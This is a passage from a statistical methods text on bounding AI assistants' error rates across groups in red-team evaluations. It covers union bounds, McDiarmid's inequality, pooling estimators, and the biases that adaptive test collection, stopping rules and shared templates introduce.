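The wider intervals let the team decide what to report after seeing the results. It can highlight whichever group looks worst, because the confidence level applies to all the intervals at once. It can also compare groups without widening the intervals further. When every interval holds, the gap between groups C and A (C's error rate minus A's) is at least C's lower limit minus A's upper limit, and at most C's upper limit minus A's lower limit. The Clopper–Pearson intervals put that gap between about −2 and 25 percentage points, so these tests do not establish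 that the assistant does worse in language C than in language A.

*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) uses the same technique on 72 tasks in three families. For each of four comparisons between methods, it bounds the chance that a task improves and the chance that it gets worse, separately in each family. The resulting 24 Clopper–Pearson intervals, each with an allowance of 0.05/24, combine into bounds on all four overall differences. The researchers chose these bounds after they knew the outcomes, so the bounds are weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

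### Dividing the allowance unequally

The allowances only have to add up to $\delta$. A team that is most worried about its smallest group could give 4 of the 5 percentage points to group C, 0.9 to group B and 0.1 to group A. The table compares the resulting half-widths from Hoeffding's inequality.

| Group | Alone | Equal split | Most of the allowance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
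| B | 9.6 | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| C | 21.5 | 24.5 | 22.1 |

Group C regains most of the precision it lost to the correction, and group A, which has more tests than it needs, has its interval widened by less than a point. The team must choose the split before it sees the results. Otherwise it could give the largest allowance to whichever group needed a narrower interval to support the conclusion the team wanted.

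A team that wants to support claims, and doesn't need an interval for every group, can sometimes avoid splitting the allowance. It lists its claims in a fixed order, tests each one with the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Suppose the claims are that the error rate is below 15% in group A, then in B, then in C. Groups A and B pass, but group C's one-sided upper limit is 21.4%, so the team stops and makes only the first two claims. The chance of making any false claim is still at most 5%, because the team can make one only if the first false claim on the list passes its test.

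Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, measured the benefit of this in a system that reuses stored answers when a classifier is confident that it recognises a user's request. Basu looked for the lowest confidence threshold that would, with 90% confidence, keep the share of requests both answered from storage and misclassified below 10%. With a threshold chosen using Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over 100 candidates, the system could answer 73.8% of requests from storage. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, raised that share to 94.0%.

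The order matters a great deal. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, considered the same method for a system that silences false alarms in intensive care. In 15 of 18 runs, the sequence would have stopped at its first step because the first threshold silenced no alarms and so had an upper limit of 100%. It is sensible to put the groups with the most tests first.

Syed and Yasaei used the union bound instead, and found that it made error limits hard to certify when they considered many candidate policies. With 885 candidates, they could certify a 5% limit in only 1 of 15 runs when they chose the policy on one part of the data and tested it on another. With 30 candidates, they could certify it in 7. Much of the difference arises because the union bound requires more cases as candidates are added. Showing that a rate is below 5% takes 59 error-free cases for one candidate,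 125 for 30 and 191 for 885. Adding groups to a report because they might be interesting likewise raises the number of cases needed for each group.

### Bounding the largest deviation

McDiarmid's inequality offers another route. Instead of bounding each group separately, we can apply it to the largest deviation across all the groups,

$$f = \max_g\left|\hat p_g - p_g\right|,$$

where $\hat p_g$ is the observed error rate and $p_g$ the fixed group rate. If $f$ is small, every group's estimate is accurate.

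If the groups don't overlap and their sizes are fixed, changing one test in group $g$ moves $f$ by at most $1/n_g$, as it did for the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. The squares of these limits again add up to $\sum_g 1/n_g = 0.0305$. Group C accounts for 82% of this total, though it has less than 2% of the tests. With 95% probability, $f$ exceeds its expected value by no more than $\sqrt{0.0305\ln(20)/2}$, or 21.4 points. Without group C, this limit would be 9.1 points.

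This looks better than the union bound's 24.5 points for group C, but it isn't finished. As with the gap, the inequality only limits how far $f$ can rise above its expected value, which is not zero, so we need a separate bound on $E[f]$. The mean of a quantity is never more than the square root of its mean square, and the largest squared deviation is never more than the sum of them all. Since a single right-or-wrong mark has variance at most 1/4,

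$$E[f] \le \sqrt{\sum_g \operatorname{Var}(\hat p_g)} \le \sqrt{\sum_g\frac{1}{4n_g}} = 8.7 \text{ points}.$$

The complete bound is 30.1 points, and it applies equally to all three groups. The union bound is tighter for each of them, especially group A, where it gives 3.5 points. McDiarmid's inequality compares even less well as groups are added. With ten groups of 40 tests, the sum of $1/n_g$ is 0.25, and its deviation term is 61 points before we add the expected value, while the union bound gives 27.4 points in total.

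McDiarmid's inequality is more useful when a huge number of overlapping groups share one pool of tests. For each group, take the share of *all* tests that are both in the group and wrong, and let $f$ be the largest gap between such a share and its expected value. Changing one of $N$ tests moves $f$ by at most $1/N$, even with infinitely many groups. For 2,240 tests, $f$ exceeds its expected value by at most 2.6 points with 95% probability, and the number of groups affects only that expected value. As with random group sizes, the difficulty is that converting the share into an error rate for group C requires multiplying by 56, which turns 2.6 points into 145.

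### Overlapping and infinite families of groups

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, proved a bound that covers infinitely many groups but still depends on each group's own number of tests. Let $\mathcal G$ be the family of groups and $\mathcal H$ the set of systems under test. The evaluator draws $n$ tests independently from one pool, of which $n_g$ fall in group $g$. Write $L(h\mid g)$ for the true error rate of system $h$ in group $g$, and $L_n(h\mid g)$ for the observed rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every system and every group at once,

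$$\left|L(h\mid g)-L_n(h\mid g)\right| \le \min\left\{9\sqrt{\frac{D}{n_g}},\;\; 7\sqrt{\frac{D\,L_n(h\mid g)}{n_g}}+\frac{16D}{n_g}\right\},$$

where

$$D = 2\ln\Big(\Pi_{2n}\big((\ell\circ\mathcal H)_{\text{thresh}}\big)\,\Pi_{2n}(\mathcal G)\Big)+\ln\frac{8}{\delta}.$$

The complexity term $D$ replaces $\ln(2K/\delta)$ in the union bound. $\Pi_{2n}(\mathcal G)$ is the largest number of ways in which the groups can divide $2n$ inputs into members and non-members. Groups that contain the same inputs count only once, so $D$ can be finite even when the family of groups is infinite. The other factor counts the patterns in the systems' errors in the same way. The symbol $\ell\circ\mathcal H$ stands for the systems' error scores, which lie between 0 and 1, and "thresh" means turning each score into a yes or no at every possible cut-off. A single system with right-or-wrong marks has only three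 patterns: the marks themselves, all errors and all passes.

With three groups there are three membership patterns, so at 95% confidence $D = 2\ln 9+\ln 160 \approx 9.5$. The first expression, $9\sqrt{D/n_g}$, is at least 100 percentage points, and so gives no information, until $n_g$ exceeds $81D$, which is about 770 tests. The second expression becomes useful sooner when errors are rare. It drops below 100 points at 152 tests if there are no errors, and at about 260 if a tenth of the tests are errors. In the running example, the theorem gives no information about groups B and C, and it gives group A a half-width of 15.9 points, compared with 3.5 from the union bound.

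The theorem is therefore the wrong choice for three languages, but it suits families that the union bound can't handle. One example is the family of groups "prompts longer than $t$ words" for every possible number $t$, fractions included. There are infinitely many such groups, but a cut-off can divide 4,480 prompts sorted by length in only 4,481 ways. $D$ rises from 9.5 to 24.1, and the first expression becomes informative at about 1,950 tests instead of 770. Because the bound holds for every cut-off at once, the evaluator can look for the worst one after seeing the results, provided they fixed the family beforehand.

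More complicated families have a larger VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. The length cut-offs have VC dimension 1, because no cut-off can include the shorter of two prompts and leave out the longer. If both the groups and the error patterns have VC dimension at most $d$, Tosh and Hsu's half-width is at most proportional to $\sqrt{(d\ln n+\ln(1/\delta))/n_g}$.

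Tosh and Hsu wanted this bound for multi-group learning, which aims to train one predictor that does almost as well in each group as the best benchmark predictor for that group. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, later studied the case where each group has some benchmark classifier that never errs. The error of the trained classifier then falls roughly as $1/n_g$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, even for infinite families of finite VC dimension. Similarly, when red-teaming finds no failures in a group, the upper limit on that group's error rate falls roughly as $1/n_g$. The paper also proves a guarantee for any single group that doesn't depend on the number of groups. In the same way, a customer who will only use language C can rely on the uncorrected interval for C.

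The cost of covering all groups together, on the other hand, seems to be real. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, proved that no learning method can avoid a factor of $\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal G|}$ in general, where $|\mathcal G|$ is the number of groups. In their construction, every input is a string of $m$ coin flips and each group contains the inputs where one particular coin shows heads, or tails. Only one coin has any bearing on the right answer, and its influence is slight. The learner has to work out which coin it is, and the more coins there are, the more likely it is that an irrelevant one looks informative by luck. Whatever method the learner uses, for at least one choice of coin there is a probability of at least 1/4 that some group's excess error reaches

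$$\frac{1}{64}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal G|)}{n\,P(g)}},$$

with $P(g)$ the chance that an input belongs to the group. Strictly speaking, this is a limit on training predictors and not on estimating error rates. But estimation runs into the same problem: the more groups there are, the further the unluckiest one is likely to be from its true rate.

Sun and colleagues also looked at a learner that divides the inputs into regions, where all inputs in a region belong to exactly the same groups, and fits each region separately. In their example, its error grows with $\sqrt{|\mathcal G|}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal G|}$ because each region has little data.

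### What an overall guarantee can hide

An evaluator could avoid all these corrections by giving one bound for the overall error rate, but in the running example that would leave group C almost unprotected. Group C supplies 1.8% of the tests, so even if the assistant got every prompt in language C wrong, the overall rate would be at most 1.8 points higher than if it got them all right.

Syed and Yasaei saw a milder version of this in their study of 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. They set a limit of 5% on the share of silenced alarms that were genuine, and the overall rate stayed within that limit in all three repetitions of the experiment. About 6% of the recordings evaluated had no usable pulse signal. In that group, 16 of the 213 silenced alarms (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where all the signals were present. The group without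 a pulse signal exceeded the limit in two of the three repetitions.

These counts overstate the evidence, since the same alarms recur across the repetitions. The interval for the worst repetition ran from 3.8% to 18.1%, which includes rates below the limit. Still, the group without a pulse signal did worse in every repetition, and also when the limit was 10%. Syed and Yasaei point out that the guarantee had not failed, because it never covered subgroups.

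Guaranteeing each group separately often fails for lack of data. Basu tried it on eight kinds of request, or intents, again with a limit of 10% and 90% confidence. The overall guarantee had used 549 calibration cases, meaning cases set aside for choosing the threshold. Only one intent, checking a calendar, had enough cases to pass, with 167. The other seven had 32 to 78 each, and Basu estimates that an intent needs about 120. In a second dataset with 20 intents, the largest had 16 cases and none passed.

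The figure of 120 comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Its one-sided half-width at 90% confidence falls below 10 percentage points at 116 cases, and at that size only a group with no errors would pass. Guaranteeing all eight intents at once would raise the requirement to about 220 cases each. An exact binomial limit requires only 22 error-free cases for one intent, or 42 per intent for all eight at once. So some of the seven failures may be due as much to the choice of bound as to the shortage of data.

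Even exact limits don't help when groups are very small. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports an attempt to certify a confidence threshold separately for each language in two multilingual datasets. The attempt failed for all 51 languages in one dataset and all 15 in the other. At the strictest threshold in the larger dataset, certification required 45 error-free items, but no language had more than 26 items.

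*Certify, Report, or Refuse* proposes giving a group no certificate if its bound is too high. The overall certificate is kept, and remains valid because the union bound covered it along with the groups. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a set of statistical tools for medical imaging, lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes can combine to define a group. Sutariya and Petersen test each group against its complement, for example women under 25 against everyone who is neither female nor under 25, since comparing all pairs of 50 groups would take 1,225 tests. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results. But a minimum size removes the groups about which least is known, and readers may take the lack of a result for a group as reassurance.

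### Borrowing data from other groups

Each bound so far relies on a group's own tests. Pooling methods also use the other groups, on the assumption that error rates in different groups are likely to be similar. A common version moves each observed rate part of the way towards a shared average $m$:

$$\tilde p_g = m + w_g(\hat p_g-m),\qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_g}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ measures how much the true rates vary between groups, and $\sigma^2/n_g$ is the variance due to chance in group $g$. Large groups have a weight $w_g$ near 1, so their estimates barely change. In the running example, the estimated average is 5.5%, and the estimated weights are 0.97, 0.80 and 0.44 for groups A, B and C. The groups' estimates become 3.1%, 5.9% and 7.4%, compared with an observed rate of 10% for group C. Three groups are too few to estimate $\tau^2$ well, but the calculation shows how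 much the method can change a small group's estimate.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, let the average depend on what the groups have in common. Their regression predicts a group's rate from attributes such as age and sex and other information about its members. A separate term for each group lets its rate differ from this pattern, and a penalty keeps the difference small unless the data support a larger one. They tested the method on evaluation samples of 5,000 hospital admissions, split into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 cases. The estimates were much more accurate than those made separately for each group, particularly for small groups, and the confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower.

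*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) combines effects for each attribute in a similar way, and can also use results from other evaluations of the same model, such as those by a developer's other customers. One experiment evaluated an income classifier in 50 US states and territories, with groups defined by race, sex and age. With a tenth of the available data, using results from other states roughly halved the estimates' average error in a typical state, compared with separate estimates, though it increased the error in two states. In each of 20 speech-recognition tasks, using results from the other tasks cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

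These are large gains for point estimates, but the intervals do not come with the same kind of guarantee. Herlihy and colleagues note that their estimates are more accurate because they are biased, so ordinary intervals around them would be too narrow. They use a special resampling method instead, and its intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. But that result is averaged over all the groups and 20 samples, so it could hold even if the intervals for one unusual group nearly always missed, and that group may be the one a red team most needs to know about. Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinking estimates towards a common value understates the differences between groups, which could make a system look fairer than it is.

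Both methods also assume that the variance of a single test is the same in every group, so a group's standard error depends only on its size. This can be badly wrong for rare errors, because the variance $p(1-p)$ depends on the error rate. In the running example, the shared variance comes mostly from group A and implies a standard error of 2.9 points for group C, but the correct figure at an error rate of 10% is 4.7. An ordinary 95% interval for group C based on the shared variance would run from 4.4% to 15.6%, far narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval of 2.8% to 23.7%. If group C's true rate were 10%, intervals based on the shared variance would contain it only about 82% of the time. Herlihy and colleagues use the shared variance only to weight the groups in their regression, where a wrong value makes the estimates less precise but does not stop them from converging on the true rates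 as the groups grow.

A better variance formula would fix part of this, but not the underlying problem. We can use the 2,000 tests in language A to learn about the error rate in language C only if we assume that the two rates are related. The Clopper–Pearson interval can't use that assumption, because it holds for any error rate in language C, however different from the others.

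## How adaptive collection breaks the independent-sample bounds

The intervals so far assume that the team fixed its plan before seeing any results. To check this, an evaluator needs the collection log, which lists the tests in order, with their inputs, their marks, and any notes on why the team moved on or stopped.

### Four questions for a collection log

| Did earlier results influence… | Assumption that fails | Trace in the log |
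|---|---|---|
| which group the team tested next? | A group's size does not depend on its own results | Groups that began with errors grow large, and groups that began with passes stay small |
| which inputs it tried within the group? | Every test is a fresh draw from one list | New inputs reword earlier failures, and errors come in runs or become more common over time |
| when it stopped? | The team chose the number of tests in advance | Testing tends to end on an error, or just after the rate passes a round number |
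| which cases it kept? | The record contains every test | Serial numbers are missing, passes are rare or absent, or the reported count stops short of the log |

Some of these traces are easy to check, such as whether each group's last test is an error. If the team fixed the number of tests in advance and drew its inputs at random, each of group C's 40 tests was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is an error is 4 in 40, or 10%. The chance that all three groups end on an error is 3% × 6% × 10%, or about 1 in 5,600. If all three do, the team almost certainly stopped testing in response to errors. A log without such traces is weaker evidence that the team did not adapt, because a team can react to its results in ways that leave no obvious pattern. A written plan that predates the tests is better evidence.

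### Bounded differences are not enough

Suppose the team has two templates for language C. One always makes the assistant fail and the other never does. The team tosses a coin to pick a template and fills it in with 40 different topics. The observed error rate is then either 0% or 100%, and its expected value is 50%. It would always miss that value by 50 points, even with 40,000 tests.

The measured error rate is certain to miss the true rate by 50 points, because all 40 tests share one template. If the tests were independent, McDiarmid's inequality would put the chance of such a miss at no more than $2e^{-2\cdot 40\cdot 0.5^2} = 2e^{-20}$, or about 4 in a billion. An evaluator who checked only for bounded differences would wrongly apply this bound, since changing one mark still changes the average by only 1/40.

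The proof with the sealed envelopes fails at the first envelope. Before the team opens any envelope, the expected final rate is 50%. The first envelope reveals which template the coin picked, so the expectation jumps to 0% or 100%, and the other 39 envelopes don't change it. This is still a martingale, because 0% and 100% average to 50%. But the two possible values after the first envelope differ by 1, and the proof requires them to differ by at most 1/40. That limit holds only if the first result doesn't affect the later ones, and here all 40 results are the same. If we use the correct limit of 1 for the first step and 0 for the rest, the bound becomes $2e^{-0.5}$, or about 1.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

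Concentration is possible without independence, but Kontorovich and Raginsky describe the general principle as requiring inputs that are only weakly dependent. Their method limits how much each test matters after averaging over the tests that follow it. *Concentration inequalities for dependent Random variables via the martingale method* does this with a matrix of coefficients that measure how far one result can shift the distribution of later ones. In the coin example, the first result completely determines the other 39, so the matrix multiplies the limit of 1/40 by 40.

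*Concentration without Independence via Information Measures* (Esposito and Mondelli, 2023) instead computes a bound as if the tests were independent, then multiplies it by a factor that accounts for the dependence. In the crudest version, this factor is the largest ratio, over all outcomes, of an outcome's actual probability to its probability under independence. Forty errors in a row have probability 1/2 in the coin example, but $1/2^{40}$ for independent tests with the same 50% error rate. The factor is therefore $2^{39}$, or about 550 billion. Multiplying the independent-sample bound of 4 in a billion by this factor gives over 2,000, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

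Few real templates are this extreme, but a team that finds a weak spot and keeps testing it creates the same kind of dependence, because an early result determines what many later tests contain. Kaur argues that an expert who issues a hundred probes, each conditioned on the last, has run only one trial. Templates shared within a fixed test set also create dependence, but evaluators can often correct for it. With adaptive collection, the observed rate can still be close to the average conditional error rate, which is the average of each test's chance of failing given the earlier results. If all 40 tests in the coin example fail, the first had a 50% chance of failing and each later one had a 100% chance given the first. The average conditional error rate is then 98.75%, close to the observed 100%, while the fixed group rate is still 50%.

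### Following errors from group to group

A milder kind of adaptivity affects only the choice of group. The team keeps one list of inputs per language and always draws from it at random, but uses earlier results to decide which language to test next. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. A group's results are not an ordinary sample, even though each test in the group has the same chance of an error, because earlier results affect how many tests the group gets.

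Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, showed that the group's average is too low in expectation. Their smallest example has two groups and three tests. The team tests each group once and then gives the third test to the group with the higher observed error rate, or to group 1 if they are tied. Suppose both groups have a true error rate of 10%:

| First results (group 1, group 2) | Probability | Third test | Expected final rate, group 1 | Expected final rate, group 2 |
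|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass | 81% | Group 1 | 5% | 0% |
| Error, pass | 9% | Group 1 | 55% | 0% |
| Pass, error | 9% | Group 2 | 0% | 55% |
| Error, error | 1% | Group 1 | 55% | 100% |

The figure of 55% is the average of a first result of 100% and a second that is expected to be 10%. Weighting each row by its probability gives an expected rate of 9.55% for group 1 and 5.95% for group 2. In general, with true rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the biases are

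$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac12\,\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

Group 2 shows why the bias is negative. In 90% of searches, it passes its first test, is never tested again, and finishes with an observed error rate of 0%. The other 10% of searches begin with an error and would all have to finish at 100% for the average to reach 10%. But nine times out of ten, the error leads to a second test, which lowers group 2's expected rate to 55%.

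This also explains why conditioning on the group's size doesn't work here, though it worked when the team drew inputs from a mixed pool and sorted them afterwards. If group 2 ended up with two tests, its first test must have been an error.

Nie and colleagues proved that, after any fixed number of rounds, the expected observed error rate in every group is at most the true rate if the rule for choosing groups meets two conditions. The first, *Exploit*, requires that if the team would test group C next given the record so far, it would also do so if C had shown a higher error rate over the same number of tests, with everything else unchanged. The second, *Independence of Irrelevant Options*, requires that if the team doesn't pick group C, C's results don't affect which other group it picks. With only two groups, Exploit is enough. A group's expected observed rate equals its true rate only if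 the number of tests in the group doesn't depend on the group's own results.

Many standard search algorithms meet both conditions, including the greedy rule in the example, a version of it that sometimes picks a group at random, and upper-confidence-bound methods, which give extra credit to groups with few tests. A red team that shifts its tests toward languages where it has found more errors will therefore tend to make the assistant look *safer* in each language than it is.

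The size of the bias depends on how much one result changes later testing. If one group's error rate is far above the rest, the others get few tests whatever their results, and the bias in the weakest group can be small. Nie and colleagues also simulated 10,000 greedy searches over five groups, using scores drawn from normal distributions instead of right-or-wrong results. After 100 rounds, at least three of the five averages were below their true values in 66% of the searches.

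Running more rounds does not always make a group's average score more accurate. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, give an example with two groups whose scores follow a standard bell curve around zero. The search tests group 1 once and abandons it permanently if the score is extreme in either direction. Otherwise, it tests only group 1 from then on. If 5% of scores count as extreme, group 1 receives an average of about 950 of the first 1,000 tests. But in 5% of searches, its average rests on a single extreme score, which further testing of group 2 cannot correct.

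Nie and colleagues' simpler remedy is to draw two inputs each time the team picks a group, using the first result to steer the search and the second only for estimation. This makes the estimates unbiased, but they use only half of the tests. The other remedy adds random noise to the choice of group, then estimates the true rates that best explain the results, given the choices. It greatly reduced the bias in their simulations, but it requires knowing the selection rule. A team has to build either method into the collection, so neither can correct the estimates from an existing log.

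### Stopping on an error and reporting the worst group

Stopping rules can push the other way. Suppose a team tests a single group until it finds an error, then stops and reports the observed rate. With a true rate of 10%, it has a 10% chance of stopping after one test and reporting 100%, a 9% chance of stopping after two and reporting 50%, and so on. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the expected observed rate for a true rate $\mu$ as

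$$\frac{\mu\ln(1/\mu)}{1-\mu},$$

which is 25.6% when $\mu$ is 10%. The exaggeration is worse for rarer errors. At a true rate of 1% the expected observed rate is 4.7%, and at 0.1% it is 0.69%, nearly seven times too high.

Choosing what to report after seeing the results has a similar effect. If ten groups each have a true error rate of 10% and 40 tests, the group with the most errors will have an observed error rate of 17.8% on average. The union-bound intervals still hold, but the estimate for the group selected this way is too high.

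Shin and colleagues put these effects into one framework, built on the idea of an *optimistic* rule. To check whether a rule is optimistic, imagine changing one of a group's results from a pass to an error while leaving everything else alone:

| Optimistic rule | Effect of turning a pass into an error | Bias of the group's observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The group gets at least as many tests | Zero or negative |
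| Stopping | Testing ends no later | Zero or positive |
| Choosing | The team is at least as likely to report this group | Zero or positive |

Each row assumes that the other two decisions do not depend on the results. Exploit and Independence of Irrelevant Options together imply optimistic sampling, so the first row includes Nie and colleagues' theorem. The second row includes Norman Starr and Michael Woodroofe's 1968 result that stopping when an average crosses an upper boundary biases the average upwards, whatever the boundary's shape.

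The reason for the opposite signs is easiest to see in a formula. Let $\hat\mu$ be the group's observed rate when testing ends and $N$ its number of tests. For a group chosen in advance,

$$E[\hat\mu]-\mu = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{E[N]}.$$

The covariance is positive if the group tends to get more tests in campaigns where it shows a high error rate, and negative if it tends to get fewer. Testing the group more after it shows errors makes the covariance positive, so the bias is negative. Stopping at the first error makes the covariance negative and the bias positive, because the shortest runs show the highest rates. The formula holds because the expected number of errors is always $\mu$ times the expected number of tests. Averaging the observed *rates* from many campaigns doesn't recover $\mu$, but dividing their total errors by their total tests does in the long run.

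In the running example, the smallest group has the highest observed rate and the largest group has the lowest. Stopping on errors could produce this pattern, but so could real differences between the languages, and the counts are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

When a team uses all three kinds of rule together, the bias can go either way. Shin and colleagues provide a test for its direction, based on a quantity that equals $1/N$ if the team reports the group and zero if it doesn't. If turning a pass into an error can never lower this quantity, the reported rate is too high on average or exactly right. If it can never raise the quantity, the reported rate is too low on average or exactly right. They applied the test to lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the group with the highest average. It favours groups with high observed rates, stops when one group has far more tests than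 all the others combined, and reports that group. Its sampling rule pulls the estimate down and the other two rules push it up, but the net effect is that the reported group's average is too high.

Observed error rates tend to be too low for the groups that a search does *not* report. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that under lil'UCB a group's average is too high in the searches that pick it and too low in those that don't. A limit on the number of tests can have the same effect with a single group. Suppose the true error rate is 10% and the team stops at the first error or after 20 tests, whichever comes first. The observed rate averages 25.1% over all runs, but 12% of the runs reach the limit without an error and show 0%, while the rest average 28.6%. A record with no errors therefore underestimates the true rate,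 even though this stopping rule overestimates it on average.

### When only the successful attacks survive

The biases described so far occur even when teams record every test. Some teams save only the attacks that worked, since those are the ones developers need to fix. Every saved case is then an error, so the observed error rate is 100% whatever the true rate.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports all 82 attack attempts by its 20 participants, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate was 63%, or 80% if the ambiguous attempts count as successes. If the paper had reported only the 52 successes, readers could not tell whether they came from 60 attempts or 60,000. Treating them as 52 errors in 52 tests would give a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 93.2% to 100%, which would exclude the true rate in almost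 any real campaign.

A better inequality can't solve this, because adaptively collected data can carry no information about the error rate. Suppose a team keeps attacking until it has 52 successes and saves nothing else. Its file holds 52 error marks whether the true rate is 1% or 90%. To contain the true rate 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, an interval based on those marks would have to cover at least 95 of the 100 percentage points on average. The file still proves that the assistant can fail in those 52 ways, which may be all the team wanted to know.

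Discarding only some of the passes also distorts the rate. If a team keeps every error but only a share $q$ of the passes, a true rate $p$ will appear as roughly

$$\frac{p}{p+q(1-p)}.$$

If the true failure rate is 10% and the team keeps one pass in five, the measured rate is 36%. An evaluator can reverse the calculation to estimate the true rate if the team discarded passes at random and recorded the fraction it kept. A count of the discarded tests is better because it gives the exact total number of tests.

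The count must use the same unit as the errors. In the stereotyping study, an attempt was a conversation, which ran from 1 to 26 turns and averaged 6.7. The 82 attempts therefore contained about 550 turns, so the 52 successes amount to about 9 per 100 turns.

Developers seldom publish enough to check any of this. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the disclosures described how the tests depended on one another. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such problems often cannot be corrected afterwards unless the team logged its data in great detail. They ran their own experiments partly because existing logs were insufficient for their analysis.

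### Biased estimates and intervals that miss

An estimate is biased if its average over many repeated campaigns differs from the true rate. An interval fails if it misses the true rate more often than its confidence level allows. A collection method can cause either problem without the other.

In the coin example, the observed rate is unbiased because it averages 50%, the true rate, over many coin tosses. But the nominal 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is either 0% to 8.8% or 91.2% to 100%, so it never contains the true rate.

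Stopping at the first error has the opposite effect. With a true rate of 10%, the observed rate is about two and a half times too high on average, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate 99.6% of the time. If the first test is an error, the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The interval excludes the true rate only if the first error takes at least 54 tests to appear, because the upper limit is then below 10%.

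The same is true of group C if the team had decided in advance to stop at the fourth error. The usual estimator, which gives 10%, would then be too high on average, and an unbiased one would give 3/39, or 7.7%. An exact interval for this stopping rule runs from 2.8% to 20.9%. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval, from 2.8% to 23.7%, contains that interval, so it is still valid but wider than necessary.

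Using the interval itself to decide when to stop is much more dangerous. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that the error rate in language C is above 10%, when it is exactly 10%. After each test, the evaluator calculates a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower limit and stops as soon as it exceeds 10%. If the evaluator checked the limit only once, after a number of tests fixed in advance, the chance of a false claim would be at most 5%. Checking after every test raises that chance to 12.4% within 40 tests, because a random run of errors has many opportunities to push the limit above 10%. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas use a stopping boundary of this kind in their simulations, and warn that it produces too many false positives to serve as a valid test.

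Correcting the bias in the observed rate would not solve this, because the repeated checking breaks the guarantee. If the evaluator keeps testing indefinitely, the lower bound is certain to exceed 10% eventually, even though the true rate never does.

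## Adjusting for tests that share a template or prompt

Some dependence between tests exists before the first one runs because of how the team built them. The team may have reworded one template ten times, planned to sample five answers to each prompt, or had one person write a hundred tests. An evaluator who knows which tests share an origin can correct for this dependence.

Suppose group B's 200 tests came from 20 templates, drawn independently from a long list, with 10 variants of each. Hoeffding's half-width of 9.6 points is for 200 independent tests, and the team may have far fewer.

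### New variants or new templates

Whether the variants count as dependent is determined by which error rate the team wants to estimate. If it wants only the average over these 20 templates, and it drew each template's variants independently, the 9.6 points still hold because the templates are fixed, like the 40 hand-picked prompts discussed earlier. If the team wants the error rate for the whole list, the 20 templates are themselves a sample, and one failing variant makes it more likely that the other nine fail too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits Abadie and colleagues with the general point that whether clustering matters depends on the sampling method, not on correlation alone.

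Zhou and Wang (*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, 2026) measured what can happen when a guarantee based on some groups is applied to others. They studied detectors that answer only when a risk score is low enough. They used a calibration sample to set the cut-off so that, with 90% confidence, the error rate among the answers stays below a limit. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that calibration and later cases could swap places without changing any probabilities.

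A simulation with six groups of differing difficulty compared two ways of splitting the data. A random split put every group in both the calibration and test sets, while a grouped split used three groups for calibration and the other three for testing. With Clopper–Pearson bounds and a limit of 10%, the error rate exceeded the limit in none of 100 random splits and in 27 of 100 grouped splits. The method allows this in about 10 of 100 splits. For a red team, the random split resembles trying new variants of old templates, and the grouped split resembles trying new templates.

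The failures came from the hardest groups. In recordings of seven types of machine, the error rate exceeded the 40% limit in 63% of the grouped runs that tested on valves and in none of the others. These percentages will not carry over to red-team tests, because the experiments used weak sound detectors and simulated groups that were designed to differ sharply. But the cause is general, since three calibration groups are a sample of three however many cases each contains. Zhou and Wang also tried setting a cut-off for each calibration group and using the strictest. In the simulation with a 10% limit, this reduced the share of runs over the limit from 27% to 1%, but the share of inputs that the detector answered fell from 62% to 2%. This method still gives no formal guarantee for a new group.

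### Colouring a dependency graph

To correct for shared templates, we can draw a dot for each test and a line between any two tests that may depend on each other. This drawing is called a dependency graph if any two sets of tests with no line between them are independent. We then colour the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Tests of one colour are independent of each other, so the fewer colours we need, the closer the sample is to an independent one.

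Zhang (2021), in *When Janson meets McDiarmid*, gives an example with nine tests. Three depend on each other, as three variants of one template might, and the other six are independent of all the others. The first three form a triangle, so each needs its own colour. The other six can reuse any of these, so three colours are enough.

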